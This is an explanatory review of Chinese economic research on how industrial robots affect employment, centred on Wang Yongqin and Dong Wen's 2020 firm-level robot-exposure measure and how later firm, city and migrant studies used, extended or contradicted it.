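# How Chinese research on robots and jobs received Wang Yongqin and Dong Wen's 2020 study

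## What did Wang and Dong measure, and what did they find?

In 2020 the economists Wang Yongqin and Dong Wen published *How the Rise of Robots Has Affected China's Labor Market* in the *Economic Research Journal* (*Jingji Yanjiu*). They studied how industrial robots had affected employment at China's publicly listed manufacturers and found that robots replaced labor. At the time, economists writing about robots and work in China mostly built theoretical models or compared whole industries and provinces, and very few had looked at individual companies. Wang and Dong also estimated a company's exposure to robots without knowing how many it owned, using a method that later researchers borrowed.

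An industrial robot is an automatically controlled machine that its owner can reprogram for different production jobs, such as welding car bodies or stacking boxes. This definition excludes software and machines that can do only one job, such as capping bottles, even if they run by themselves.

China had 550 industrial robots in 1999 and 1.357 million in 2022, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures cited by Liu Dongsheng and Wang Yongzhong (2025) in *机器人应用对就业转移的影响*, a paper on robots and workers' moves between regions. The IFR is the industry's trade body, and most research on robots and jobs uses its counts. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) report in *The Rise of Robots in China* that the Chinese stock grew by an average of 38% a year between 2005 and 2016. Dong Xuebing, Pan Deng and Chi Ruonan (2022), in *工业机器人如何重塑中国就业结构？*, a study of how robots reshape the mix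 of jobs, give 133,000 robots for 2013 and 783,000 for 2019, or growth of about 34% a year. From that 2019 figure to the 2022 one, growth averaged about 20% a year, although the average yearly increase rose from roughly 110,000 robots to 190,000.

China overtook Japan in 2016 as the country with the most industrial robots, and in 2019 it accounted for 37% of the world's new installations. These figures come from *工业机器人如何影响中国劳动力市场？*, Song Xuguang and Zuoma Huaqing's later study of listed manufacturers, which follows Wang and Dong's method. Most Chinese firms still had no robots. In a survey that Song and Zuoma cite, 2% of firms had robot production lines in 2008 and 13% had them in 2017.

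### Why the effect on jobs is uncertain

Robots affect a firm's employment in two opposing ways. When they take over tasks that people used to do, the firm needs fewer people for the same output, which economists call the displacement effect. But robots also cut costs, so the firm can charge less and sell more, and it may have to hire people to meet the extra demand. This is called the productivity effect.

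In an invented factory, 100 people make 1,000 pumps a day. Robots take over a fifth of the work, so 80 people can make the same 1,000 pumps. If sales stay flat, 20 jobs go. If cheaper pumps sell so well that the factory makes 1,250 a day, it needs all 100 people again, and beyond 1,250 it needs more. Output must therefore rise by 25% to offset the displacement of 20% of the work. Theory alone does not determine whether a given factory will reach that level, which depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price and whether the firm can expand. On the firm's ability to expand, Liu and Wang found that robots created fewer jobs in cities where land and similar resources were scarce.

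Robots often benefit different workers from the ones they harm. Zhao, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Industrial robot application and total factor productivity of manufacturing enterprises*, describe a "substitution effect" that falls mainly on low-skilled workers and a "creation effect" that raises demand for highly skilled ones, such as robot engineers. A total headcount shows only the net result of the two effects. If a factory lost 20 welders and hired 5 engineers, for example, its headcount would show only a loss of 15 jobs.

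### From industry counts to a firm's exposure

To find that balance for individual firms, a researcher would ideally know how many robots each firm has. The IFR surveys robot manufacturers around the world every year, according to *How artificial intelligence affects the labour force employment structure*, but it publishes statistics only by country and industry, with figures for Chinese industries from 2006 on. The figures show how many robots Chinese carmakers have in total, but not how many any one carmaker has.

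Exposure fills the gap with an estimate. It spreads national industry figures over smaller units according to what those units looked like in an earlier year. The idea comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which applied it to local labor markets in the United States. Wang and Dong applied it to firms. Song and Zuoma set out the formula and credit Wang and Dong with the step from industry to firm. The base years below are Song and Zuoma's.

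They begin by matching the IFR's industries to those in China's official industrial statistics. For each industry they divide the number of robots in a given year by the number of people who worked in that industry in 2010. The result is a robot density, usually in robots per 1,000 workers. Then they turn to the firm. They take the share of its employees who worked in production in 2011 and divide it by the median share among all the manufacturing firms in the sample. Multiplying the two numbers gives the firm's exposure:

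$$\text{exposure}_{ijt} = \frac{\text{robots}_{jt}}{\text{workers}_{j,2010}} \times \frac{\text{production share}_{i,2011}}{\text{median production share}_{2011}}$$

Here *i* stands for the firm, *j* for its industry and *t* for the year.

Suppose an industry has 10 robots per 1,000 workers, and production workers make up 50% of staff at the median manufacturing firm. A firm in that industry with 60% of its staff in production scores 10 × 60/50 = 12, and one with 40% scores 10 × 40/50 = 8. Wang and Dong make this adjustment because industrial robots do production work, so a company with most of its staff on the factory floor has more jobs that robots could do than one made up mostly of designers and salespeople.

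If the industry's density later doubles to 20, the two firms score 24 and 16. The gap between them has widened from 4 to 8, and it is this kind of difference that lets a researcher ask whether the more exposed firm also shed more workers. (In percentage terms the firms have moved together, since both scores doubled.)

Using old base years keeps later changes in the workforce from distorting the measure of robot exposure. Suppose the industry in the example has 10,000 robots and a million workers, and half the workers then lose their jobs because foreign orders collapse. Dividing by current employment would give 20 robots per 1,000 workers instead of 10, though nobody had bought a robot, and a statistical analysis would wrongly attribute the layoffs to robots. Dividing by the 2010 workforce leaves the figure at 10. Fixing the production share prevents a similar mistake. A firm that replaces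 its welders with robots ends up with a smaller share of production workers, so using its current share would make the firm appear less exposed because it had automated.

This method suits listed companies because their staff breakdowns are available. Song and Zuoma got the breakdowns from Wind, a Chinese financial database. The industry half of the formula varies far more than the firm half, as a selection of their calculations shows.

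| Industry | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber and plastics | 19.6 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| Cars and other transport equipment | 3.6 | 16.0 | 40.2 |
| Electrical equipment | 1.1 | 10.9 | 30.3 |
| Food | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Textiles | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

*Robot exposure in Chinese manufacturing, in robots per 1,000 workers, from Song and Zuoma.*

A firm's score on this measure depends much more on its industry than on the share of its staff in production. With a median production share of 50%, the highest possible weight is 2, for a firm whose staff all work in production. A textile company with that weight would have scored about 0.4 in 2019, while a carmaker with only a tenth of its staff in production would have scored about 8.

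Exposure also differs from adoption, which is a firm's actual purchase or use of robots. Every firm in an industry with robots gets a positive exposure score, even if it has never bought one. The measure is still useful for studying how the spread of robots affects firms generally, because a company can lose orders, and then workers, to a rival that automated first. But a link between exposure and employment may not be due to the firm's own robots.

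### The case for an instrument

Freezing the base years keeps changes in the workforce from distorting the measure, but it doesn't control for the reasons an industry buys robots, some of which affect employment directly.

A shortage of workers can distort a simple comparison of robot exposure and employment. If young people stop applying for factory jobs, employers may buy robots because they cannot fill their vacancies. Employment falls and exposure rises, but the robots are a response to the shortage, so the comparison would overstate how much they reduced employment. A boom can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. An industry with many orders may hire people and buy robots at the same time, which makes the robots look harmless, or even good for jobs, when they may have held hiring back.

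Fixed effects help only in part. A firm fixed effect controls for whatever stays constant about a company, such as its location or the temperament of a long-serving boss, and a year fixed effect controls for whatever affects all companies in the same year. Neither accounts for a labor shortage that worsens in one industry but not in others.

So economists look for an instrument, something that affects robot use in China but has no other connection with Chinese hiring. They usually choose robot use in the same industry in another country. If Korean and Chinese electronics firms both install more robots in the same years, a likely reason is that robots for electronics have become better or cheaper everywhere, since a shortage of workers in Guangdong would not explain the increase in Korea.

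Song and Zuoma chose South Korea. They replace the Chinese robot numbers in the exposure formula with Korean ones but keep the Chinese firms' weights. They then estimate how much of each firm's exposure the Korean figures predict, and relate employment only to that predicted part. This excludes any part of Chinese robot use that had purely Chinese causes.

An instrument has to meet two conditions. The first, and the only one that is easy to check, is that it predicts the variable it stands in for. Song and Zuoma point out that foreign companies supplied more than 70% of China's robots, with Korea among the main sources, and that the two countries' robot industries developed along similar lines. The F-statistic, the standard test of predictive strength, is about 20 in most of their estimates, above the customary minimum of 10, so the Korean numbers do predict the Chinese ones.

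The instrument must also affect Chinese employment only through Chinese robots, which no statistical test can establish. Song and Zuoma argue that no evidence links Korean robots to Chinese factory jobs in any other way, but this is the weaker half of their case. Korean and Chinese companies sell electronics and cars to many of the same customers, so a worldwide slump in phone sales could reduce both robot purchases in Korea and jobs in China. Korean factories that automate may also take business from Chinese competitors. A foreign instrument helps by removing the influence of conditions specific to China, but conditions that the two countries share can still affect the results.

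### What it means that robots replaced labor

Wang and Dong found that displacement at China's listed manufacturers outweighed any hiring that came from lower costs and higher output. In the pump factory example, this corresponds to output below 1,250 pumps. The result is stronger than showing that robots can do what workers did, because a firm's total employment includes the people it hired as it grew. Song and Zuoma applied the same kind of exposure measure to 1,156 listed manufacturers between 2011 and 2019 and also found that exposure reduced employment growth. The size of their estimate depends on their own sample and their Korean instrument, so it cannot be used in place of Wang and Dong's.

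The finding concerns employment at listed firms, not the total number of jobs lost in China. A welder who leaves a listed carmaker may find work at a parts supplier, a delivery company or a small unlisted workshop, so the carmaker's employment can fall without a fall in the country's. Cheaper cars can also create jobs at dealerships and repair shops, and the carmaker's payroll doesn't include that part of the productivity effect. Listed companies are also unusual because they tend to be large and can raise money for expensive machinery more easily than the small private firms that make up most Chinese manufacturers.

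Wang and Dong (2023) followed up with *Of Machines and Men*, published in another Chinese journal, *The Journal of World Economy*, which examined robots' effect on labor income rather than the number of jobs. This matters because pay and employment can move in different directions. Suppose a firm has 80 production workers who earn 6,000 yuan a month and 20 engineers who earn 12,000, for an average of 7,200 yuan. If robots displace 40 of the production workers, average pay among the remaining staff rises 11% to 8,000 yuan, although nobody has had a raise and the firm's total wage bill has fallen by a third.

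## How did later studies of Chinese firms use and extend the paper?

Later researchers cite Wang and Dong's study as evidence that robots replaced labor, and some also use its method for estimating a firm's exposure to robots. Lin Xin and Li Chunding (2023), writing in the *Journal of Finance and Economics*, cite its finding that robots reduced listed manufacturers' demand for labor. Liu and Wang cite it for a narrower point, job polarization, in which high-skilled and low-skilled jobs grow while middle-skilled jobs shrink.

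Song and Zuoma borrowed Wang and Dong's formula almost unchanged, but Lin Ling, Zeng Haijian and Xiang Qiuhua changed it a good deal. In *机器人兴起对地区养老保险收入的影响* (2024), a study of robots and pension contributions, they credit Wang and Dong but weight each firm by its share of its industry's workforce in 2012, whereas Wang and Dong used the share of the firm's staff who worked in production. If two carmakers have the same mix of staff but one has 10,000 employees and the other 1,000, Wang and Dong's formula gives them the same exposure, while the later one gives the larger firm a score ten times as high. Estimates from papers that credit Wang and Dong for their measure therefore may not be directly comparable.

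### Slower growth at listed manufacturers

The closest extension is Song and Zuoma's study of how exposure affected yearly headcount growth at listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2019. A 1% rise in exposure lowered that growth by about 0.026 percentage points.

The number looks negligible, but 1% is a very small step for something that was growing by about a third each year. If exposure doubles, the same estimate implies growth about 1.8 points lower. The average firm in the sample grew by 4.8% a year, so it would still grow, at about 3%. Starting from 1,000 employees, it would have about 1,159 after five years instead of 1,264. That is a loss of 105 jobs at a firm that never shrank. (The arithmetic suits industries with many robots. Song and Zuoma use the logarithm of exposure and seem to add one before taking it, so doubling a tiny exposure changes little.)

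Carmakers' exposure rose elevenfold over the period. The estimate implies that their growth in 2019 was about 6 percentage points lower than if exposure had stayed at its 2011 level. That difference is larger than the average firm's growth rate, which is a reason not to apply the coefficient to such a large change in exposure.

Song and Zuoma also split net growth into job creation (growth at firms that expanded) and job destruction (shrinkage at firms that contracted). In the basic estimates, a 1% rise in exposure reduced creation by 0.016 points and raised destruction by 0.010, so slower expansion accounted for most of the effect. With the Korean instrument, the total effect hardly changed, at 0.025, but the split became 0.012 for creation and 0.014 for destruction.

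Every version of the main estimate controls for the firm's revenue, which removes some of the productivity effect. The estimate is therefore closer to the displacement effect alone than to the full effect of robots on jobs.

Song and Zuoma found that a 1% rise in exposure lowered the growth of research staff by 0.103 points and that of production workers by only 0.032, with no clear effect on managers. This is odd, because industrial robots do jobs such as welding and stacking rather than research. Song and Zuoma suggest that researchers change jobs more readily, but the effect came mainly from less job creation, and the rise in job destruction among researchers was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for research staff also rests on 4,257 observations, about half as many as the estimate for production workers.

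Ownership matters even more. At state-owned firms, a 1% rise in exposure lowered growth by 0.071 points, while at other firms the estimate was 0.006 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Song and Zuoma attribute the difference to state firms having more production staff. But state firms are also under pressure to protect jobs, which should make them slower to replace workers.

### Similar data, different results

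*The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure* (Yanshan University, 2026) covers listed manufacturers over the same years, 2011 to 2019, and also finds that displacement outweighed job creation. It finds polarization too, with job creation stronger for high-skilled and low-skilled workers and displacement stronger for those in the middle. This is hard to reconcile with Song and Zuoma's finding of large losses among research staff, who are among a manufacturer's most skilled employees. The two studies' agreement on net displacement supports Wang and Dong less than two independent confirmations would, because both teams matched industry robot counts to much the same companies in the same period.

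Tian Gaoliang, Shi Nuo and Liu Xiaofeng found an effect in the opposite direction using similar data. In *智能制造与劳动力成本粘性* (2023), they study why firms are slow to cut labor costs when sales fall. At listed companies between 2010 and 2020, a 1% rise in revenue went with a 0.456% rise in labor costs, but a 1% fall in revenue went with a fall of only 0.143%, because firms keep people they expect to need again. In industries with more robots, firms cut labor costs more readily, by reducing headcount rather than pay.

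That sounds like displacement, and Tian and his colleagues cite Wang and Dong for it. But Tian's team also found that firms in industries with more robots employed more people in total. The link was weaker in years when revenue fell, and it appeared only at firms with a highly educated workforce.

Several differences could explain the change of sign. Tian and colleagues gave every firm its industry's robot density, without adjusting for the firm's own staff, and more than a third of their observations come from outside manufacturing. They also looked at the number of employees instead of its growth. They used no foreign instrument for their headcount estimate, so it could reflect a boom that led an industry to hire people and buy robots together. The missing instrument probably isn't the full explanation, because Song and Zuoma's estimate stayed negative with or without one. The two teams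 also disagree about ownership. Tian and his colleagues found that robots made labor costs more flexible at private firms and had no clear effect at state ones.

Lin Ling and her colleagues studied the question using companies' pension contributions. Chinese employers pay a percentage of wages into the pension system, so their contributions fall if they employ fewer people or pay them less. The researchers ranked listed companies by exposure to robots and divided the ranking into 20 steps. Using American robot figures as the instrument, they found that moving up one step reduced a company's pension contributions by 4.4% and its contributions per employee by 3.6%.

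The 4.4% figure reflects lower contributions for a workforce of a given size, not a loss of jobs, because Lin Ling and colleagues control for the number of employees in that regression. They report that headcount also fell, especially at companies with many production workers or less-educated staff, but they summarize those results without giving the estimates.

They also estimate that contributions dropped by 26.5% after a "major event", a sharp rise in a company's exposure. They say this usually happens when a company invests heavily in robots, but their formula can't show that, because the only part that changes from year to year is the number of robots in the whole industry. A company can therefore have a major event without buying any robots.

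### What happened at firms that bought robots

Studies of adoption look at firms' own robot purchases. Li Lei, Wang Xiaoxia and Bao Qun (2021) matched data on Chinese industrial firms from 2000 to 2013 with records of robot imports. Lin Ling and colleagues report their result as a 0.086% rise in a firm's employment, approximately, for every 10% increase in the value of its robot imports. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 workers that doubled its imports would add only about six jobs. In labor-intensive industries, robot imports reduced employment, so displacement occurred there too.

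Freeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, used similar import records for 2001 to 2012, when most of China's robots came from abroad. They found that using robots raised a firm's employment, output, productivity and average wages. They also estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers. Both findings can be true if the estimate refers to a fixed level of output, because a firm that uses robots would still need more staff if its sales grew enough.

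A later study in *Management World* used robot prices to avoid comparing firms that chose to buy robots with firms that didn't. According to Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics, the researchers found that a 1% fall in prices between 2015 and 2023 raised firms' employment by about 0.008%, mainly because cheaper robots cut production costs. Halving the price would add only about 0.6%, or six jobs in a firm of 1,000. Firms that adopt robots have gained jobs outside China too. Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, found that investment in robots by Canadian firms was associated with higher total employment.

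Cheng Hong, Chen Wenjin and Li Tang reached a different answer in *机器人在中国：现状、未来与影响* (2018), a study of robot use and its effects. They used the 2018 round of the China Employer–Employee Survey, which covered 1,882 firms in five provinces, and paired each robot user with a non-user of similar size, ownership, industry, export status and capital per worker. Between 2015 and 2017, employment fell by 1.5% a year at the users and grew by 1.1% a year at the non-users. The number of skilled staff grew faster at the users, but the number of unskilled staff fell by 1.7% a year there while growing by 1.2% at the non-users.

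The comparison is weak evidence because only 246 firms in the survey used robots and growth rates varied widely. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the gap of 2.6 points is about twice its margin of error, just enough to take seriously. The gap for unskilled workers, 2.9 points, is smaller than its margin of error of about 5 points.

Cheng Hong and colleagues then multiplied 2.6% by the 13% of firms that used robots and concluded that robots had displaced about 0.3% of the workforce. But these firms were much bigger than the others and employed 37% of the workers in the sample, so weighting by workers gives almost 1%. Both figures assume that robots had no effect on firms without them.

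A 2025 paper in Beijing University of Technology's journal on how robots and artificial intelligence affect Chinese workers uses the same survey for 2016 to 2018. At firms with robots, the share of production workers was 14% lower than at other firms, the share of research and technical staff was 5% higher, and average pay was 15.7% higher. Because the staffing figures are shares, they don't show whether a firm lost production workers or only hired more engineers. The result for research staff is in the opposite direction to Song and Zuoma's.

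### How adopters can grow while exposed firms shrink

Firms that buy robots already differ from other firms. In the 2018 survey, firms with robots had 1,189 employees on average, compared with 306 at firms without them, and were more likely to export. They also held about five times as many patents and received more than three times as much in government subsidies. Such a firm may have been about to expand anyway, and in a simple comparison the new jobs would look like an effect of its robots. Matching firms on size and industry helps, but it can't account for expected orders that only the managers know about.

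Selection can also make robots look worse for jobs than they are, if firms buy them because they can't find workers. Cheng Hong and colleagues think labor shortages and rising labor costs were an important reason for China's robot boom, which may partly explain why the robot-using firms in their study shrank.

Timing probably matters as well. The import studies end in 2012 and 2013, when China had a small fraction of the robots it has now. Early buyers had few automated rivals, so lower costs could win them a lot of new business. A firm that automated in 2017 may only have been keeping up with rivals that had already done so.

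Even if robots create jobs at the firms that buy them, total employment can fall, because some of the new business comes from competitors. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, 200 of them at a firm that installs robots and 800 at its rivals. The firm cuts its prices, wins orders and grows to 220 workers, while its rivals shrink to 740. Employment rises by 10% at the adopter but falls by 4% across the industry. A researcher who compares the adopter with its rivals will find a gap of 17.5 percentage points in favor of robots, but 7.5 of those points come from the rivals' job losses. Comparing the whole industry with one that has no robots will show a loss.

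In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found this pattern in France. French manufacturers that adopted robots hired more workers, but they took business from their competitors, and overall employment in the industry fell.

Wang and Dong's measure is closer to the industry comparison, because it averages over both adopters that grew and rivals that lost business. Song and Zuoma found that more exposed firms had lower returns on equity, slower growth in assets and more debt. They blame the cost of installing robots, which is possible, but the same results would also be expected at firms whose competitors automated first. Song and Zuoma can't separate the two explanations because their data don't show which firms bought robots. The same ambiguity may explain why pay was higher at robot users in the employer survey but fell with exposure in the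 pension study.

Robots can also affect employment at firms in other industries. Song and Zuoma found that employment grew more slowly at firms whose customers' industries used more robots, and that the slowdown was larger at firms whose suppliers' industries used more robots. Their estimates therefore don't show the increase in hiring that cheaper parts from suppliers might have brought.

### Firms that the listed samples leave out

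Song and Zuoma chose listed companies partly because the main database of Chinese industrial firms has serious gaps after 2007, and robot use grew rapidly after 2010. This gave them detailed staff records but almost no small firms. Of the roughly 9,700 observations in their employment estimates, 133 come from small and micro firms and 8,140 from large firms. The estimated effect on small and micro firms is six times that on large firms, but this is only weak evidence because there are so few observations of the smaller firms.

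Few companies enter or leave the sample. The 1,156 companies contribute 10,277 observations over nine years, or nearly nine each, so almost all of them were present throughout. The formula needs a firm's staff breakdown for 2011, which rules out companies founded later. Song and Zuoma also removed companies that had made losses for two or three years in a row. If automated rivals drove a manufacturer out of business, its lost jobs would probably be missing from the estimate, and so would the jobs at a robot maker founded in 2014. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from listed firms alone which effect is larger.

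The provincial half of Lin Ling and colleagues' pension study covers some of the missing employers, because unlisted firms pay into the same provincial funds. When a province's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, its employee pension fund's income fell by about 10% and the number of working contributors fell by about 11%. The separate scheme for residents who aren't covered through an employer showed no clear effect, as one would expect if the losses came from company jobs.

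Lin Ling and her colleagues found that contributions fell most at listed companies where many employees had little education, but that fund income fell least in provinces where many workers had little education. They conclude that such workers lost jobs at one company but found others nearby, often in services or in firms with few robots. Even the fall in contributors may overstate the loss of work, since someone who leaves a factory for casual delivery work can drop out of the employee pension scheme while still working.

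## Do the US findings of Acemoglu and Restrepo hold in Chinese cities?

The US findings hold only in part. The Chinese study closest in design to Acemoglu and Restrepo's also found that robots reduced employment and hourly pay. Other researchers used the same IFR robot counts, often for the same years, and found that robots increased factory work, created more jobs for rural migrants, or mainly moved workers between industries and places.

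### What Acemoglu and Restrepo measured

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, which are areas of the United States where most residents also work. For each zone they took the rise in robots per worker in each of 19 industries and weighted it by that industry's share of local jobs before robots spread. For a Chinese city, with 2000 as the base year, the same kind of measure looks like this:

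$$\text{exposure}_{ct} = \sum_{s} \text{share}_{cs,2000} \times \frac{\text{robots}_{st}}{\text{workers}_{s,2000}}$$

Here *c* stands for the city, *s* for the industry and *t* for the year. Suppose 10% of a city's workers made cars in 2000 and 5% made electronics, and no other local industry uses robots. If the car industry now has 20 robots per 1,000 workers and electronics has 10, the city's exposure is 2 + 0.5, or 2.5 robots per 1,000 workers.

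To exclude robot purchases with purely American causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. They also checked that the most exposed zones had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and that the car industry alone did not explain the result.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. This amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. (If 60% of the population works, 1,000 workers belong to a population of about 1,670, and 0.39% of 1,670 is 6.5.) The six include jobs in areas such as shops and construction, which were lost because customers had less to spend.

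Nationally, the estimates shrink to 0.2 percentage points for employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% for wages. They shrink because robots in one zone make goods cheaper for buyers in all the others, and some of the profits go to owners elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between zones to estimate the national effects, because comparing zones shows only how much worse one did than another.

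### Why a city and a firm give different answers

None of these numbers is comparable with Wang and Dong's finding that exposure reduced employment at listed manufacturers. Wang and Dong followed jobs in a firm, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo followed people in a place, so the same event can count differently in each study.

| Event | Firm's headcount | Share of local people in work |
|---|---|---|
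| A laid-off worker joins another local employer | Falls | Doesn't change |
| A laid-off worker retires early | Falls | Falls |
| A laid-off worker leaves the city | Falls | Falls by less |
| A café near the factory lays off a cook | Doesn't change | Falls |

The third row matters a great deal in China because many workers there are migrants. In a city with 1,000 adults and 600 jobs, losing 100 jobs cuts the share of adults in work from 60% to 50% if everyone stays. If the 100 people who lost them leave, 500 of the remaining 900 adults have work, or 56%.

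### Studies that found losses

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's research design to China with few changes. Their worker data came from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey of the same people every two years. They followed workers in 127 cities from 2010 to 2016 and compared each person's responses with their own earlier ones.

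When exposure rose by one standard deviation, a person became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, a drop of about 7% from the average. Most of the drop came from higher unemployment, and about 1 point came from people leaving the labor force. Hourly earnings fell by 8%. Those who kept working put in 8% more hours, and the effect on annual earnings was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The losses fell mainly on men, the less educated, and prime-age and older workers. Older workers also retired earlier, while younger ones took more training.

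The Chinese result has the same direction as the American one, but the sizes aren't comparable because the Chinese estimate is for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure and the American estimate is for one more robot per 1,000 workers.

In an earlier version of the work, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, Giuntella and Wang (2019) estimated the fall in a person's chance of having a job at 3%, less than half the later figure. They also compared whole cities between 2000 and 2016 and found that the losses were concentrated in the state-owned sector. This fits Song and Zuoma's finding that exposure slowed growth at state-owned listed firms far more than at others. Places with more exposure also had more strikes and protests, mainly over layoffs and pay.

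Kong Gaowen, Liu Shasha and Kong Dongmin (2020) combined regional employment figures with industry robot counts. According to Lin and Li, Kong et al. also found that wider use of robots lowered local employment.

Guo Han and Feng Xingyuan (2026) found a different kind of loss in *人工智能时代的工资与劳动*, using 7,674 observations from a household finance survey between 2015 and 2019. As exposure rose, people's monthly pay went up, but they earned less over the year because they worked fewer months, and fewer days in each month. Income fell more in cities with many service jobs.

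This is nearly the reverse of the lower hourly pay and longer hours that Giuntella and colleagues found. Longer shifts on fewer days could account for some of the difference, since monthly pay isn't an hourly rate. Guo and Feng also included only people who had worked at some point in the previous year, so their estimates miss anyone who was jobless throughout it.

### Studies that found gains

Lin and Li studied 277 cities over two periods, 2005 to 2010 and 2010 to 2015. In their main estimate, the share of economically active people who worked in manufacturing rose by 0.0137 for each additional robot per 1,000 manufacturing workers.

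They describe this as 0.0137 percentage points, but their formula defines the outcome as a fraction, the number of manufacturing workers divided by the number of economically active people, so a change of 0.0137 is 1.37 percentage points. In a city with a million economically active people, that is 13,700 jobs rather than 137. The standard error of 0.007 also suggests this reading, because 554 observations could hardly be enough to estimate an effect on local employment to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

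The larger reading is probably right, but it's hard to believe that robots created that many jobs. If 200,000 of the million people work in manufacturing, one more robot per 1,000 of them means 200 robots, and 13,700 jobs is nearly 70 per robot. More likely, the cities whose industries were buying robots were also attracting factory work for other reasons. Lin and Li tested for one such reason, an older trend, and found no link between later exposure and manufacturing employment in the 1990s. That is stronger evidence against a long-standing advantage than against a boom that began after 2005.

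Overall employment also didn't rise, because the share of people working in services fell by 0.0140 in the same cities, cancelling the gain in manufacturing. (Lin and Li count everything outside manufacturing, farming and mining as services.) The manufacturing gain was statistically significant only in eastern China and, when they split workers by education, only among university graduates.

Qi Xiulin, Zhang Tian and Xu Wei studied migrant workers from the countryside, a group that robots might be expected to hurt badly. Their conference paper, *机器人真的取代农民工了吗？* ("Are robots really replacing migrant workers?"), used national surveys of migrants from 2013 to 2018. They adjusted each city's migrant employment rate for differences in age, sex, education and other characteristics, and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots raised the rate by 0.35 standard deviations. Because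 the rate varies little from city to city, this is a gain of about 0.9 percentage points on an average of 85%.

Qi and colleagues think one reason is that robots break up skilled work into simpler tasks. Checking circuit boards, for instance, once took technical knowledge, but with a robot it may only require seeing whether a reading is within range. They have no direct data on tasks, but migrants' wages were slightly lower in more exposed cities, as one would expect if the work had become simpler. That estimate is only weakly significant.

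Wei Xiahai, Zhang Peikang and Du Yuhong (2020), in *机器人如何重塑城市劳动力市场*, also found that robots were good for migrants, but the outcome they measured was which city a migrant worked in. They modeled how about 2,300 migrants, surveyed in 2012, 2014 and 2016, chose among roughly 100 cities. In the text they report that one more robot per 10,000 workers made a city 4.4% more likely to be chosen. That figure matches a version of the model that leaves out air pollution, house prices and minimum wages. With those included, the effect is about 2%, and with foreign robot use as the instrument it is about 7%.

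Even the 7% doesn't show that robots created jobs. Everyone in the sample was living as a migrant in some city, so the model leaves out people who gave up and went home. The model also compares cities, and a city with a large car or electronics industry may attract migrants for reasons the controls don't cover.

### Movement between industries and places

Manufacturing's share of jobs at China's registered urban employers rose to 29% in 2013 and then fell to 22% by 2019. Dong Xuebing and colleagues asked how much robots contributed to manufacturing's decline relative to services. They used the same family survey as Giuntella and colleagues, but with the rounds from 2014 to 2018.

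They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 manufacturing workers moved about 0.17 percentage points of employment from manufacturing to services. Between 2013 and 2017 the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by 2.29, which implies a shift of 0.38 points. Manufacturing's share of the two sectors' combined employment fell by 3.02 points over those years, so robots would explain about an eighth of the fall.

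Dong and colleagues found that the shift into services came from people just out of school, who chose services more often, and from workers who moved in from other industries. Some of it also came from people who stayed in the same job while their employer was reclassified as a service business. The study found no clear sign that laid-off factory workers were taking jobs in services such as shops and delivery firms, nor did it find that robots made manufacturing workers more likely to become unemployed. A factory can shrink without laying anyone off if it hires fewer school leavers, so a study that follows only people who already have jobs would miss much of the effect.

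The evidence on movement between places is just as divided. According to Liu and Wang, Chen Yuanyuan, Zhang Jing and Zhou Yahong (2022) used census data and found that robots reduced the rate of outside workers moving into a city. This contradicts Wei and colleagues, and Liu and Wang note that nobody has explained why. Wei and colleagues looked at where migrants were working, regardless of when they had arrived, while Chen's team looked at new arrivals. This may explain the difference, since a city can have many migrants and still attract fewer newcomers than before.

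Liu and Wang studied people who had left home. When robot exposure rose in migrants' home cities, they were more likely to return from another province, especially if they were low- or middle-skilled. Liu and Wang found no clear effect on moves within a province. They attribute the returns to robots narrowing the gap in wages and industry between provinces, which left less reason to work far away. This is compatible with Chen's finding, because someone who returns home isn't an outside worker. The effect was absent in the biggest cities and in the east and northeast, so it mostly concerns inland places that used to send workers to the coast.

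### Why the results point in opposite directions

| Study | Years | Countries used for the instrument | What happened as exposure rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuntella and colleagues | 2010–2016 | Nine in Europe | Fewer people had jobs |
| Lin and Li | 2005–2015 | Brazil, Mexico, India, Indonesia | More factory jobs, fewer service jobs |
| Qi and colleagues | 2013–2018 | United States | More migrants had jobs |
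| Wei and colleagues | 2012–2016 | United States, Japan, Germany, Sweden, South Korea | More migrants chose the city |
| Dong Xuebing and colleagues | 2014–2018 | India | Jobs shifted toward services |
| Liu and Wang | 2014–2018 | United States | More people returned from other provinces |
| Guo and Feng | 2015–2019 | United States | Less time worked, higher monthly pay |

Differences in the years studied can't explain why some studies found job losses and others found gains, because the two groups cover many of the same years. They may explain a narrower disagreement. Lin and Li found a shift from services to manufacturing, while Dong Xuebing and colleagues found the reverse, but most of Lin and Li's period came before manufacturing's share of urban jobs peaked in 2013. Lin and Li also warn that displacement could come to dominate as robots spread. The closest thing to a test is Dong and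 colleagues' split of their own data, in which jobs still shifted toward services in 2016–2018, but less than in 2014–2016.

The choice of countries for the instrument probably matters less than it seems to. Lin and Li, Qi and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all got positive estimates with or without their instruments. Qi's team also modeled its American instrument on Wang and Dong's, yet the two studies' results have opposite signs. However, nobody seems to have run the same city model with both European robots and Brazilian or Indian ones. European robots are a risky choice for China because Lin and Li found that robots in six of the nine countries affect Chinese factory jobs through trade.

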